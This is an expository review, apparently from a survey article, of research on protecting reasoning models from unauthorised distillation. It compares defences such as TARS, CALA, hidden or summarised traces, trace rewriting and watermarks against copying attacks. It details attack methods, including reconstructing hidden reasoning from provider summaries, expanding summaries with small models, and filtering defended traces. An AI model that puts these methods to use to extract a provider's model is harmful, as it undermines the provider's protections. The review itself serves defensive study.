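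TARS deletes expressions of uncertainty first, followed by plans and then self-checks. Within each group, it starts with the highest-scoring sentences. It keeps the problem statement and the final answer, so the teacher's measured accuracy doesn't change. It needs only one extra run of the teacher over the finished trace and no proxy student. But because the scores depend on later sentences, the provider can't show customers the reasoning while the model is still writing it.

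TARS lowered the accuracy of most students on GSM8K, MATH and DeepMath, a harder collection of maths problems, and deleting random sentences did much less harm. No student got noticeably worse on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. TARS also had no effect on the smallest Llama student's MATH score, which may have been too low to begin with. According to the paper, TARS won't work on reasoning that lacks the kinds of sentence it deletes.

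How hard the deletions are to see depends on how many there are and how one looks for them. The table gives MATH results for two strengths of TARS and one of antidistillation sampling. A language model scored the quality of the writing and reasoning from 1 to 5, and perplexity is relative to undefended traces.

| Teacher | Teacher accuracy | Quality score | Relative perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
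| Undefended | 54.7% | 4.62 | 1.00 |
| TARS, up to 10 sentences deleted | 54.7% | 4.05 | 1.46 |
| TARS, up to 30 sentences deleted | 54.7% | 2.56 | 2.75 |
| Antidistillation sampling, λ = 0.11 | 49.2% | 4.01 | 1.07 |

TARS is easier to detect by perplexity than antidistillation sampling, because each deletion leaves an abrupt jump between sentences. Antidistillation sampling keeps perplexity low partly through its loops, since a word is easy to predict after a hundred repetitions. However, a simple count of repeated tokens detects it. In a separate check on MATH, 59.5% of its traces were degenerate, compared with 1.0% of undefended traces and 0.7% of those shortened by TARS.

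TARS can't delete many sentences from a short solution without damaging it. On GSM8K, deleting up to 15 sentences removed most of the trace and so lowered the quality score from 4.89 to 1.73. A customer would notice the drop in quality even if the final answer was right.

The paper also proves an upper limit on how far the deletions can move the traces from the teacher's normal writing. If each token depends only on the m tokens before it, and every possible token always has a probability of at least γ, then k separate deletions produce a divergence of at most

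k · m · log(1/γ).

This shows that detectability grows at most in proportion to the number of deletions, but the deletions could still be easy to detect. Even for an unrealistically simple model with m = 10 and γ = 1%, the limit on the divergence for ten deletions is about 460. A divergence of only 5 would make a typical altered trace roughly 150 times as probable with the defence as without it, so the limit is far too loose to rule out a nearly perfect detector.

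The main tests of TARS used passive students, but an appendix reports tests against two adaptive attackers who ask each MATH question four times. The first discards wrong answers and keeps the longest correct one, on the theory that it has lost the least. The second also avoids repetitive traces and removes repeated tokens, and against antidistillation sampling it prefers the shortest correct answer. Against antidistillation sampling, the first method raised the student's accuracy from 7.9% to 11.0%, and the second raised it to 10.5%. Against TARS, accuracy stayed at 11.9% with the first method and fell to 9.0% with the second.

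TARS clearly resisted these attacks better, although the student distilled from it was slightly more accurate than the best one distilled from antidistillation sampling. The test used a single small student and one training run per result, so a one-point difference means little. The most likely reason TARS resisted better is that it damages every trace in the same way. Even the longest of four answers has lost its ten sentences, so the attacker has no better answer to select, even if the damage is easy to see. An attacker who repairs traces might do better, for example by asking another model to write the missing plans and checks back in. The paper tested neither this repair nor reweighting by value.

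### Training the defence into the teacher

*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (CALA) proposes a different way to produce fluent traces. It adds a small network, the adapter, that corrects the score the teacher gives each possible next token. The provider trains the adapter once and then needs no proxy student when serving customers.

Training begins with the teacher's own solutions to 6,800 maths questions. The program temporarily moves a proxy student's weights one small step in the direction that makes it worse at predicting those solutions. It then trains the adapter to shift the teacher's probabilities towards the tokens to which this worse proxy gives higher probability. It considers only the proxy's 50 most probable tokens, which excludes most nonsense, and weights the shift most heavily where the proxy is uncertain. Two further terms pull the adapted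 teacher back towards its normal predictions and towards those of one of its middle layers, which the paper uses to keep the writing natural.

These aims can conflict, so the program adjusts their balance at every step. Let u be the gradient that preserves the teacher's quality and a the gradient that harms the student. The update is u + λa, with

λ = max(0, κ − ⟨u, a⟩ / ‖a‖²).

The fraction measures how much of a is already in the update u. The tests used κ = 0.5, so a fraction of 0.2 gives λ = 0.3. If the two gradients conflict and the fraction is −0.4, λ rises to 0.9. If the fraction is 0.7, λ is zero, because preserving quality already harms the student enough. Without this rule, a teacher with about 67% accuracy on GSM8K produced a student with 42% accuracy, compared with 34% for the full method at a similar teacher accuracy.

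CALA took 31.5 seconds to generate a batch of answers that the undefended teacher generated in 25.8. Antidistillation sampling took 89.2 seconds and needed almost twice as much memory at its peak. CALA's traces were also more readable. With both teachers at about 79% accuracy on GSM8K, GPT-4o mini rated the fluency of CALA's traces at 94 out of 100 and that of antidistillation sampling's at 70. A blind check of the reasoning in 50 traces from each method found 36 valid solutions for CALA and 31 for antidistillation sampling, a difference within the range of chance. Valid solutions had to be correct at every step, complete and consistent with their answers.

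The protection was modest. Averaged over three runs on GSM8K, the teacher scored 89.4% and the passive student 57.5% with ordinary sampling. At one of CALA's stronger settings, they scored 79.9% and 47.7%, so each lost nearly ten points. With antidistillation sampling, the student scored 50.8% at a similar teacher accuracy. The student had scored 43.5% before distillation, so it still learned something from either method's traces.

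The paper did test one adaptive attacker, who used the student's original version to discard the 20% of traces with the highest perplexity. The results below are from single runs on GSM8K.

| Teacher accuracy (CALA / antidistillation sampling) | CALA, all traces | CALA, filtered | Antidistillation sampling, all traces | Antidistillation sampling, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89.7% / 89.7% | 55.5% | 56.4% | 61.0% | 59.6% |
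| 83.5% / 84.0% | 50.8% | 54.0% | 55.7% | 56.7% |
| 79.2% / 78.9% | 47.3% | 51.8% | 50.4% | 50.0% |
| 65.1% / 64.8% | 34.2% | 44.6% | 38.6% | 41.3% |

Filtering helped the attacker more against CALA than against antidistillation sampling. At the strongest setting, it raised the student's score by 10 points, to just above its level before distillation. Even when traces are fluent, a model the attacker already has can evidently use statistical signs to detect which are most harmful. CALA remained the stronger defence only at the two settings where the teacher kept most of its accuracy.

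The choice of student mattered even more than the filter. Against a Gemma student, CALA did better than antidistillation sampling at every setting. But a Qwen student scored 67.7% when trained on CALA's strongest traces, higher than the defended teacher, compared with 54.3% under antidistillation sampling. An attacker can try several students on the same files and keep the best one. The paper lists paraphrasing and attacks that check each answer with a verifier as untested, and it includes no test of reweighting.

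### Ten defences against several attacks

Each of these papers chose its own attacker. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published a benchmark that instead tests the same defences against several ways of copying a model. The attackers see only text, and each can send 1,000 queries in the main tests.

The six attacks differ in how they choose questions and how they use the answers:

- SeqKD is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses.
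- Model Leeching puts questions into fixed templates and trains only on the answer it extracts from each response.
- QEDKS starts from three questions and generates hundreds more from templates and from the teacher's own replies.
- LoRD, SODA and GAD compare the teacher's responses with the student's. SODA, for example, trains the student to prefer the teacher's answer to its own.

The more elaborate training methods did not reliably beat plain imitation. With a Llama teacher of 70 billion weights and a student of 8 billion, SODA, SeqKD and Model Leeching all reached an average accuracy of about 61% across six tests of knowledge and reasoning. QEDKS reached 59%, LoRD 57% and GAD 56%.

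Liu and colleagues then tested ten defences on a pair of Qwen models. Three are meant to make answers bad training material: antidistillation sampling, trace rewriting and DOGe, which retrains the teacher's last layer to make its outputs harder to learn from. The table shows how each changed the student's average accuracy, in percentage points.

| Attack | Accuracy, no defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
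|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | −3.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| SODA | 57.7% | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Only trace rewriting lowered accuracy against all three attacks, and by less than one point each time. Antidistillation sampling had a clear effect on QEDKS but slightly helped SODA. Liu and colleagues suggest that a change that spoils direct imitation may have less effect on a method that uses the answers differently, such as SODA, which compares pairs. None of the three defenses gave providers reliable protection across attacks.

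But the benchmark may understate how well these defences work, because its students learned little that a defence could take away. In the Llama experiments, raising the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 changed SeqKD's accuracy from 60.7% to 60.5%. Five of the six tests are multiple choice, and 80% of the questions sent to the teacher came from general conversations with chatbots. This is very different from distilling mathematical reasoning from thousands of worked solutions, where antidistillation sampling at least hurt passive students badly. The comparison also didn't repeat any training runs, so most of the differences in the table could be noise.

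Liu and colleagues tested attackers who paraphrase the teacher's answers or translate them into French and back, but only against the three defences that mark answers to prove copying. Those three, and a fourth that tests a trained model's ancestry, gave inconsistent results across attacks. The benchmark does not show whether trace rewriting or DOGe would still work against an attacker who cleans or reweights the answers.

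The remaining three defences look for suspicious queries. Two of them, MMD and SEAT, flagged every batch of QEDKS's 1,000 questions and none of the ordinary traffic. Against SeqKD, which takes its questions from a fixed pool instead of generating them, MMD flagged nothing and SEAT flagged one batch in 20. The third, PRADA, flagged none of QEDKS's batches and one of the four ordinary ones. Because the test included only four ordinary batches, the lack of false alarms from MMD and SEAT is weak evidence that they would not flag honest customers.

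An attacker facing MMD or SEAT could switch from QEDKS to SeqKD and send natural questions. In the Qwen experiments, the switch would have lowered the student's accuracy by almost six points, a larger loss than any of the altered answers caused. In the Llama experiments, it would have raised accuracy by two points.

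## Summaries in place of the model's full reasoning

An attacker who receives an altered reasoning trace can clean it, request another or give it less weight in training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead let customers read only a summary of the trace, even where the API also returns the full version in encrypted form. The attacker then has to reconstruct the missing reasoning or train the student model some other way.

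### What customers now receive

OpenAI's hosted models return a summary of their reasoning if the developer asks for one. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, an OpenAI guide from the time of o3 and o4-mini, says the company shows reasoning only as summaries "for safety". Anyone who runs gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights OpenAI has published, can read the raw reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says the hosted models will not offer this "for the time being". According to OpenAI's current guide, which uses GPT-6.2 Astra as its example, developers can set how hard a model thinks, so they can buy more reasoning but cannot read it.

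Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, written for the Claude 4 models, gives "preventing misuse" as the reason for summaries. It says that a summary keeps the key ideas of the model's thinking, and that customers pay for the full thinking, including what they don't see. With Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic sends no readable thinking unless the customer changes a setting to request a summary. An attacker can also change that setting, so the protection still depends on what the summary leaves out.

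Google's Gemini API returns summaries too. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, compared the three providers' summaries and found that Claude's were the most concise and GPT-5 mini's the longest, while Gemini's contained many conversational phrases and checks. They describe the summaries as a defence against distillation that still lets customers see something of how the model worked. However, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, note that outsiders don't know whether the providers designed their summaries for this purpose. A full trace can also contain private information, such as a password, which is another reason not to show it.

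### Stripping out the working

Jiang's *DistillGuard* compares removing the reasoning with several ways of changing it. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, answered 3,000 maths problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 general requests. Jiang applied each defence to the same saved answers and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each resulting set.

The nine settings covered four defences. In three settings, a second model paraphrased the answers at different strengths. In another three, plausible wrong answers replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the originals. Two settings cut answers off after 512 or 1,024 tokens, and the last deleted the reasoning and kept only the final answer or code. The table shows the strongest version of each defence. The maths test is MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A language model scored the conversations out of 10.

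| Defence | Student, maths | Student, code | Student, conversation | Defended teacher, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| 512-token limit | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

Removing the reasoning was the only change that did serious damage, and it did so only in maths. Jiang argues that code did not suffer serious damage because a function, unlike a bare number, already contains its working. The function body shows the student which loop to write and what to return.

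The maths figures may overstate the effect of hiding reasoning. Deleting the working from a finished solution can't make a correct answer wrong, yet the teacher's score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. The program probably lost or garbled many of the final answers along with the reasoning. If so, the student was learning from broken examples, and a provider that hid the reasoning without damaging the answers would affect the student less and its customers hardly at all.

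The undefended teacher also seems to have taught this student little or no maths. Zhang and colleagues measured the same student at 71.2% on MATH-500 before any training, though the set-ups differ. If the student gained so little, paraphrasing and wrong answers had almost nothing to remove, and their failure to lower the score is weak evidence of how they would work when distillation does help the student. An attacker whose student fell to 31.4% could also go back to the original model.

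Jiang tested only a naive attacker, who sent each prompt once and trained on whatever came back. The teacher and student were both from the same Qwen family. Jiang suggests that a better attacker could have the student write its own reasoning and check it against the teacher's final answers. Later work pursued this idea in two ways, by training a model to write the missing reasoning and by rewarding the student for correct answers.

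### Showing a rewritten trace instead

As an option between the full trace and a summary, a provider could show a rewritten trace that keeps the content but is poor training material for other models. Ding, Cui and colleagues do this in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* by deleting what they call self-talk, such as "hmm", "wait" and "let's see", and putting conclusions before the steps that lead to them.

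Their reason for deleting such small words comes from the arithmetic of training. When a student learns a token y, the training program corrects the scores it gives to every possible token. The squared length of that correction is

Σ pᵢ² + 1 − 2p(y),

where the p's are the probabilities the student gave beforehand. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the student gave "wait" a probability of 1%, the formula comes to 1.96, and if it gave 90%, only 0.02. Surprising tokens therefore account for most of what training changes, and Ding and colleagues found that students went on finding self-talk surprising throughout training. A large correction isn't necessarily a useful one, but "wait" often introduces a check, so a student that never learns to write it may also check its work less.

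Ding and colleagues first used GPT-4o to rewrite the reasoning traces, then trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to imitate its rewriting. Using this smaller model added about 4% to the computation needed to serve a large reasoning model. They trained student models of four sizes on about 17,000 traces, either original or rewritten. AIME 2024 is a much harder set of competition problems than MATH-500.

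| Student's size (billions of weights) | MATH-500, original | MATH-500, rewritten | AIME 2024, original | AIME 2024, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 72.6% | 59.1% | 15.0% | 8.8% |
| 7 | 89.0% | 80.0% | 32.7% | 22.1% |
| 14 | 90.6% | 82.3% | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| 32 | 92.7% | 89.7% | 54.2% | 46.9% |

The damage appears in students of every size tested, whereas most other defences of this kind have been tried only on small students. More data didn't repair it. With the larger OpenThoughts collection of 114,000 traces, the 7-billion-parameter student still dropped from 46.7% to 28.5% on AIME. But the largest student, which is closest to what a serious competitor would train, lost only three points on MATH-500.

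Thirty-one people compared pairs of traces, and most found the rewritten version about as informative as the original and clearly more informative than a summary. This defence therefore has a better case than summaries on grounds of openness, but it has not been tested against an attacker who tries to undo it. The missing self-talk is easy to notice, because such words fall from 2.9% of the text to 0.4%, and Ding and colleagues did not try restoring it, reordering the steps or training the student further.

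In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) used a search to find the rewriting instruction. One language model proposed instructions, and another used each of them to rewrite 100 worked solutions. Small proxy student models then trained on the rewritten solutions, and the search kept the instructions that reduced their performance most. The winning instruction was to use "an esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon".

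With gpt-oss-120b as the rewriter, a Llama student with 3 billion weights scored 8.6% on GSM8K, as mentioned earlier. A Qwen student with 1.5 billion weights fell from 74.9% to 13.6% on GSM8K and from 44.2% to 13.7% on MATH. The teacher's accuracy rose by only about 3% on GSM8K but about 22% on MATH, because the much larger rewriter corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. A rewriter no bigger than the teacher had a weaker effect, leaving the Llama student at 30.2%.

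Ma and colleagues' own control experiments cast doubt on their claim that these traces keep the meaning of the originals. When they told the teacher to write in the same obscure style from the start, the student's accuracy stayed within 3% of normal, so difficult vocabulary can't explain the harm. When they trained students on final answers alone, the Llama student scored 5.2% on GSM8K, close to the 8.6% it got from the rewritten traces. Both results fit Allouah and colleagues' finding that the typical published GSM8K trace had shrunk to two words. Some of the rewritten MATH traces may have kept their reasoning, since a language model rated them nearly as coherent as the originals (3.90 against 3.97 out of 5), though it rated how well they read and not whether every step had survived.

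The defence held up against two attackers who adapted. One paraphrased the traces with Parrot, a small program from 2021, and the other gave more weight to the most informative steps. Both trained worse student models than an attacker who didn't adapt. This is to be expected if the steps are gone, because there is nothing left to paraphrase or weight. An attacker using a model strong enough to solve the problem again from the answer might do better.

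### Writing the missing reasoning

Zhang and colleagues built a method called trace inversion, which trains a model to write a detailed chain of reasoning from a question, its answer and the provider's summary, if there is one.

The attacker starts with a surrogate, an open reasoning model that shows its full traces, and collects its answers to 10,000 public questions. A second model shortens each trace into an imitation of the provider's summaries. The attacker now has everything needed to train the inversion model, which learns to lower

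−log p(t | x, b, y),

where x is the question, b the summary, y the answer and t the surrogate's real trace. In other words, it practises turning summaries back into traces on examples where the right result is known.

Next, the attacker sends a different set of 10,000 questions to the provider's model and has the inversion model write a trace for each response. The attacker then trains the student on each trace followed by the provider's answer. The trace has to lead sensibly from the question to the answer, but it doesn't have to match the original reasoning of the provider's model.

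The imitation summaries should look like the real ones, and Zhang and colleagues could check this for GPT-5.4 mini because its API reports the number of reasoning tokens billed, which gives the length of the hidden traces. The typical real summary had 592 tokens and was about a quarter as long as the trace. The typical imitation had 537 tokens, with similar headings and the same chatty first-person style.

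One experiment compared reconstructed traces with real ones by using DeepSeek-R1, whose traces are public, as the teacher. R1's traces averaged 6,131 tokens. Those from an inversion model trained only on a far weaker surrogate, with 1.5 billion weights, averaged 4,972. Asking an ordinary model to write out the reasoning produced fewer than 1,000 tokens.

The table shows what students learned from GPT-5.4 mini. The Qwen student has 7 billion weights and the Llama student 8 billion. JEEBench consists of hard questions in physics, chemistry and maths.

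| Training material | Qwen, MATH-500 | Llama, MATH-500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| GPT's answers | 68.4% | 13.0% | 27.6% | 6.3% |
| GPT's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 16.4% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| Weak surrogate's own traces | 63.2% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 11.3% |
| Traces written with the weak surrogate's help | 73.2% | 48.3% | 31.6% | 16.8% |
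| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |
| Traces written with R1's help | 76.0% | 52.4% | 43.7% | 19.9% |

Training directly on the summaries made both students much worse, so summaries protect against an attacker who uses them unaltered. Inverting the summaries first made them useful for training. However, the largest gaps between the two methods, such as 52.4% against 16.4% for Llama, are partly due to how badly the summaries worked. Compared with the untrained students, training on the weak surrogate's version raised Qwen's scores by two or three points. It raised Llama's score by six points on MATH-500 and by almost nothing on JEEBench.

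An attacker with R1 had little reason to use GPT-5.4 mini, because R1 is about as good at these tests, its traces are free, and Llama learned more from them directly. Zhang and colleagues accept this and expect inversion to be useful when the provider's model is much stronger than any model whose traces the attacker can read.

The experiment with R1 as the teacher and the weak surrogate comes closest to that case. On JEEBench, training on written traces raised the Qwen student's score from 28.3% to 36.3%, about half of the gain from R1's real traces, which raised it to 43.7%. When the traces were written from the answers alone, without summaries, the student reached only 29.7%. In this test, a provider that stopped sending summaries would therefore have prevented most of the attacker's gain from inversion.

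The method did not work for programming. On LiveCodeBench, a test of competition-style coding, the Qwen student scored 28.9% before training and no better after learning from GPT-5.4 mini. The Llama student got worse, but it also got worse with R1's real traces, which suggests that the style of the traces caused the decline, not the inversion.

Collecting 10,000 responses from GPT-5.4 mini cost $173.28, less than two cents each. That figure excludes the cost of training the inversion model and the student, for which the researchers had eight A100 graphics processors. Accuracy kept rising with the number of queries. Qwen scored 67.0% on MATH-500 after 5,000 queries, which is below its score before training, and 80.8% after 15,000.

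### Why distillation helps reinforcement learning

All of these evaluations stop once the student has finished imitating the teacher. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a competitor wouldn't stop there, because companies usually follow distillation with reinforcement learning. The student writes several answers to each question, and a program checks them against an answer key. Training then makes the correct answers more probable and the incorrect ones less so. Reinforcement learning of this kind doesn't need a teacher, only questions whose answers a program can check.

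Small models were trained with each method alone and with both in sequence. For most of them, the teacher was Qwen2.5-14B after reinforcement learning. The figures are average accuracies on GSM8K, Minerva Math and MATH-500.

| Student | Untrained | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
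| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

Reinforcement learning beat distillation in nearly every comparison. The exception was a Qwen model specialised in maths, which often wrote Python programs and made up their output. Reinforcement learning reinforced this behaviour because the made-up output was often right. Distillation removed it because the teacher's traces contained no Python. Earlier studies disagree about which method is better. Javaheri and colleagues also tried stronger versions of distillation, such as keeping only correct traces, but these changed the scores by only about a point.

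Every student did best with both reinforcement learning and distillation. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, adding distillation raised the Qwen models' scores by about one point or less, and Llama's and Gemma's by six or seven. A defence can take away only what distillation would have added, so this difference matters for every experiment that follows.

To explain the benefit, Javaheri and colleagues use a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a student solves a problem with probability a on each attempt, then for that problem

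pass@k = 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ.

Imagine two students and two problems. The first student always solves one problem and never the other, so pass@1 and pass@128 are both 50%. The second solves each problem 5% of the time, which gives a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@128 of 99.9%. The second student scores much lower on an ordinary test but is much better prepared for reinforcement learning, which can make a rare success reliable but can't reinforce an answer the student never gives. With eight attempts per question, a 5% success rate yields at least one correct answer about a third of the time, while a 0.1% rate does so less than 1% of the time.

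In these measurements, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 more than distillation did, while distillation raised pass@k more when k was large. The loss functions explain why. Distillation heavily penalises the student for giving almost no probability to something the teacher writes, so the student has to spread probability over all the teacher's methods, including some it can't yet carry out. With reinforcement learning, the student can get the full reward by using one method that works and ignoring the rest.

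An attacker who plans to use reinforcement learning therefore only needs traces that make the student's correct answers a little less rare, even if the student remains inaccurate.

### Antidistillation sampling after further training

Javaheri and colleagues first applied this to antidistillation sampling, the method that makes a teacher choose tokens likely to harm a student. They used three strengths, at which the teacher lost 10%, 30% and 86% of its accuracy. The student was the smallest Qwen model.

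| Traces the student learned from | After distillation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% |
| Undefended | 38.0% | 40.6% |
| Low strength | 34.9% | 40.8% |
| Mild strength | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| High strength | 13.1% | 34.3% |

At the low and mild strengths, the damage disappeared. At the high strength it lasted, but no customer would accept that teacher.

However, the first two rows show a weakness in the test. After reinforcement learning, a student that had learned from good traces scored 40.6%, and one that had learned from none scored 40.3%. Good traces added only 0.3 points, so spoiling them could hardly have mattered. On Minerva Math alone, good traces added 2.5 points, and students trained on defended traces kept that benefit.

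Javaheri and colleagues repeated the test with Llama, which had more to gain. It reached 24.3% with reinforcement learning alone and 27.9% when undefended traces were added. With traces from the low and mild settings, it reached only 22.3% and 21.4%, so the attacker would have done better without them. Reinforcement learning also widened the gap between undefended and low-setting traces from 1.4 points to 5.6. The researchers suggest that the student may just have had a worse teacher, which could well be true but makes no difference to the attacker. There is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning breaks this defence for one small model, but the evidence points the other way for Llama, the model that distillation helped most. As in the earlier tests, the provider's problem is that even the low setting lost customers a tenth of the teacher's accuracy.

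### Expanding summaries with an off-the-shelf model

Their attack on summaries is simpler than trace inversion because it doesn't require training the model that writes the reasoning. The attacker gives an ordinary small model, here Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a question and a summarised solution, and asks it for a natural solution that shows all the working. The student, an untrained Llama of the same size, learns first from these expanded traces and then through reinforcement learning.

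They began with an open teacher so they could compare expanded traces with the originals. Another model summarised each solution as a list of steps with key results but no full derivations. The table includes two of the three commercial models they tested later. They also had full hidden traces from these two for comparison. Researchers have recovered such traces through API flaws that providers have since partly fixed. The last two columns average Minerva Math and MATH-500, which both draw their problems from the MATH collection.

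| Training text | GSM8K, before reinforcement learning | GSM8K, after | Harder problems, before | Harder problems, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 40.7% | 2.9% | 16.1% |
| Open teacher, full traces | 33.4% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 21.5% |
| Open teacher, expanded summaries | 24.0% | 36.7% | 10.4% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, full traces | 35.0% | 47.2% | 12.4% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full traces | 33.5% | 45.8% | 12.4% | 20.7% |

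On the harder problems, the student trained on expanded summaries started nearly three points behind the one trained on full traces but finished level with it. Both finished more than five points ahead of a student trained with reinforcement learning alone. On GSM8K, the student trained on expanded summaries scored four points lower than one trained without distillation. Javaheri and colleagues attribute this to forgetting and to training data with few easy questions. A second round of distillation and reinforcement learning, on harder questions, raised the GSM8K score to 49.0%, but the student trained on full traces then moved about two points ahead on the harder problems.

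Two control experiments show that the attack needs both the provider's summaries and a model to expand them into full reasoning. When the same small model wrote solutions without seeing the summaries, distillation brought no lasting gain, so the student was not just learning from that model. When the student trained on the unexpanded summaries, it improved at first, but the improvement had vanished by the end of reinforcement learning.

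For Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, the researchers used the summaries and answers that the APIs return to any customer. Because the three models write in different styles, the small model turned each response into a uniform list of steps and then expanded it. After reinforcement learning, students trained on expanded Claude and GPT summaries did about as well as students trained on the full traces in the table. The researchers had no full traces from Gemini, so they could only infer that its summaries leak as much. The loss on easy problems appeared again with GPT-5 mini and Gemini, but not with Claude.

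The attacker's gain from these commercial models is less clear. Full traces from Claude and GPT-5 mini produced slightly worse students than full traces from the open Qwen teacher, which anyone can download. A student with 3 billion weights evidently can't use a stronger teacher's knowledge, so this experiment shows that summaries can replace traces, but not that either was worth taking. Full traces from Claude at its highest effort helped a little more, at about 2.6 times the API cost.

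Larger student models might benefit more, but Javaheri and colleagues had too little computing power to test this. They ran reinforcement learning on four A100 or H100 graphics processors and could not train models above 3 billion weights this way. The cost of reinforcement learning matters less for a company that would do it anyway, since expanding the summaries is only a minor extra expense. A university group or a small firm may be unable to do the reinforcement learning that the attack relies on, and for such an attacker the relevant scores are those from before reinforcement learning.

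### Is preserved meaning enough to rebuild a trace?

Javaheri and colleagues argue from these results that if an output carries the same meaning as the full trace, an attacker should be able to reconstruct a trace that is good enough. They conclude that no defence that acts on single answers can stop distillation without harming customers. They also say that a defence will probably fail if it leaks enough information to reconstruct approximate traces, but this is close to true by definition. It is more useful to ask how much a particular summary leaves for the attacker to fill in.

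In their tests, the summaries left very little to reconstruct. One question asks in how many orders Cory can eat three apples, two oranges and two bananas. GPT-5 mini's summary gives the formula, calculates 5040 / 24 = 210, and confirms the result by a second method. Claude's hidden reasoning had a median length of only 175 tokens across their training questions, so even a short summary could contain most of it. R1's traces in the inversion experiments were about 35 times as long, and there the attacker recovered about half of the gain.

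The expander's own ability sets another limit. If a summary includes the line "found a suitable substitution", a strong mathematician could supply the missing steps, but a model with 3 billion weights probably couldn't, and it would fill the gap with something wrong. Expanders are least reliable on problems that the attackers' own models can't solve, which are the problems that interest attackers most. But open models keep improving, and an attacker can store today's summaries and expand them with next year's model.

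Ding and colleagues' rewritten traces are the best candidate for a counterexample. Most readers found them as informative as the originals, but every student learned less from them, so a student apparently can't always learn directly from meaning that a person can use. However, the claim is about what an attacker can rebuild, and nobody has yet published an attempt to put these traces back in order or to follow training on them with reinforcement learning. The traces from Ma and colleagues don't count against the claim, at least on GSM8K, because they seem to have lost their meaning.

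Javaheri and colleagues accept that leaving information out works, but object that customers would notice. Few customers would complain if a provider hid the hours of failed attempts that preceded a proof, but it can't leave out steps of the proof itself, because a researcher who asked for it needs every one. An attacker who asks the same question therefore receives the same steps.

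## Watermarks and fingerprints: proving copying after the fact

A provider that can't stop customers from training on its answers can still mark them and later test whether a suspect model learned from them. Without a mark, the evidence is usually circumstantial. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models resemble a competitor's in their response patterns and even in the identity they give, but that particular accusations remain in dispute. A model might introduce itself as ChatGPT because it was distilled from ChatGPT, or because its training data included some of the many ChatGPT transcripts on the web.

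### Marking text with a green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) describes the best-known watermark for text. Before the model picks a token, a program combines the preceding token or tokens with a secret key to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The program then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token. The green list changes at each position because the preceding tokens change.

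If green tokens have half of the total probability and δ is 2, the odds of a green token rise from 1 to e², or 7.4, so the model picks one 88% of the time. But if the model gives "Paris" a probability close to 1, it will write "Paris" even when that word is red. The watermark can therefore build up only where the model has a real choice of words, and it can't mark an answer that has just one correct form.

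To check a text, someone with the key recomputes the lists and counts the green tokens. As *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) points out, this doesn't require access to the model. If G of the T tokens are green, and the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).

The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is the standard deviation expected by chance. In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, chance gives about 100 green tokens. If the checker finds 130, the surplus is 30, the standard deviation is √50 = 7.07, and z is 4.24. About one in 90,000 texts written without the key would score that high. With only 20 tokens, the same 65% share of green gives a z of 1.34, which is too low to prove anything.

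A larger δ makes short texts easier to identify but pushes the model towards less natural words. Some other schemes don't change the scores. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which was the first watermark in commercial use and is built into Gemini. SynthID-Text draws many candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them, using random numbers based on the key to decide each match.

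### From marked text to a marked model

These methods identify a text, but a provider that suspects distillation has to test a model, and the model's developer won't hand over the training data. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that a student model can inherit the watermark. Training makes the teacher's tokens more probable, so if the teacher favoured certain words after "the", the student learns to favour them slightly too.

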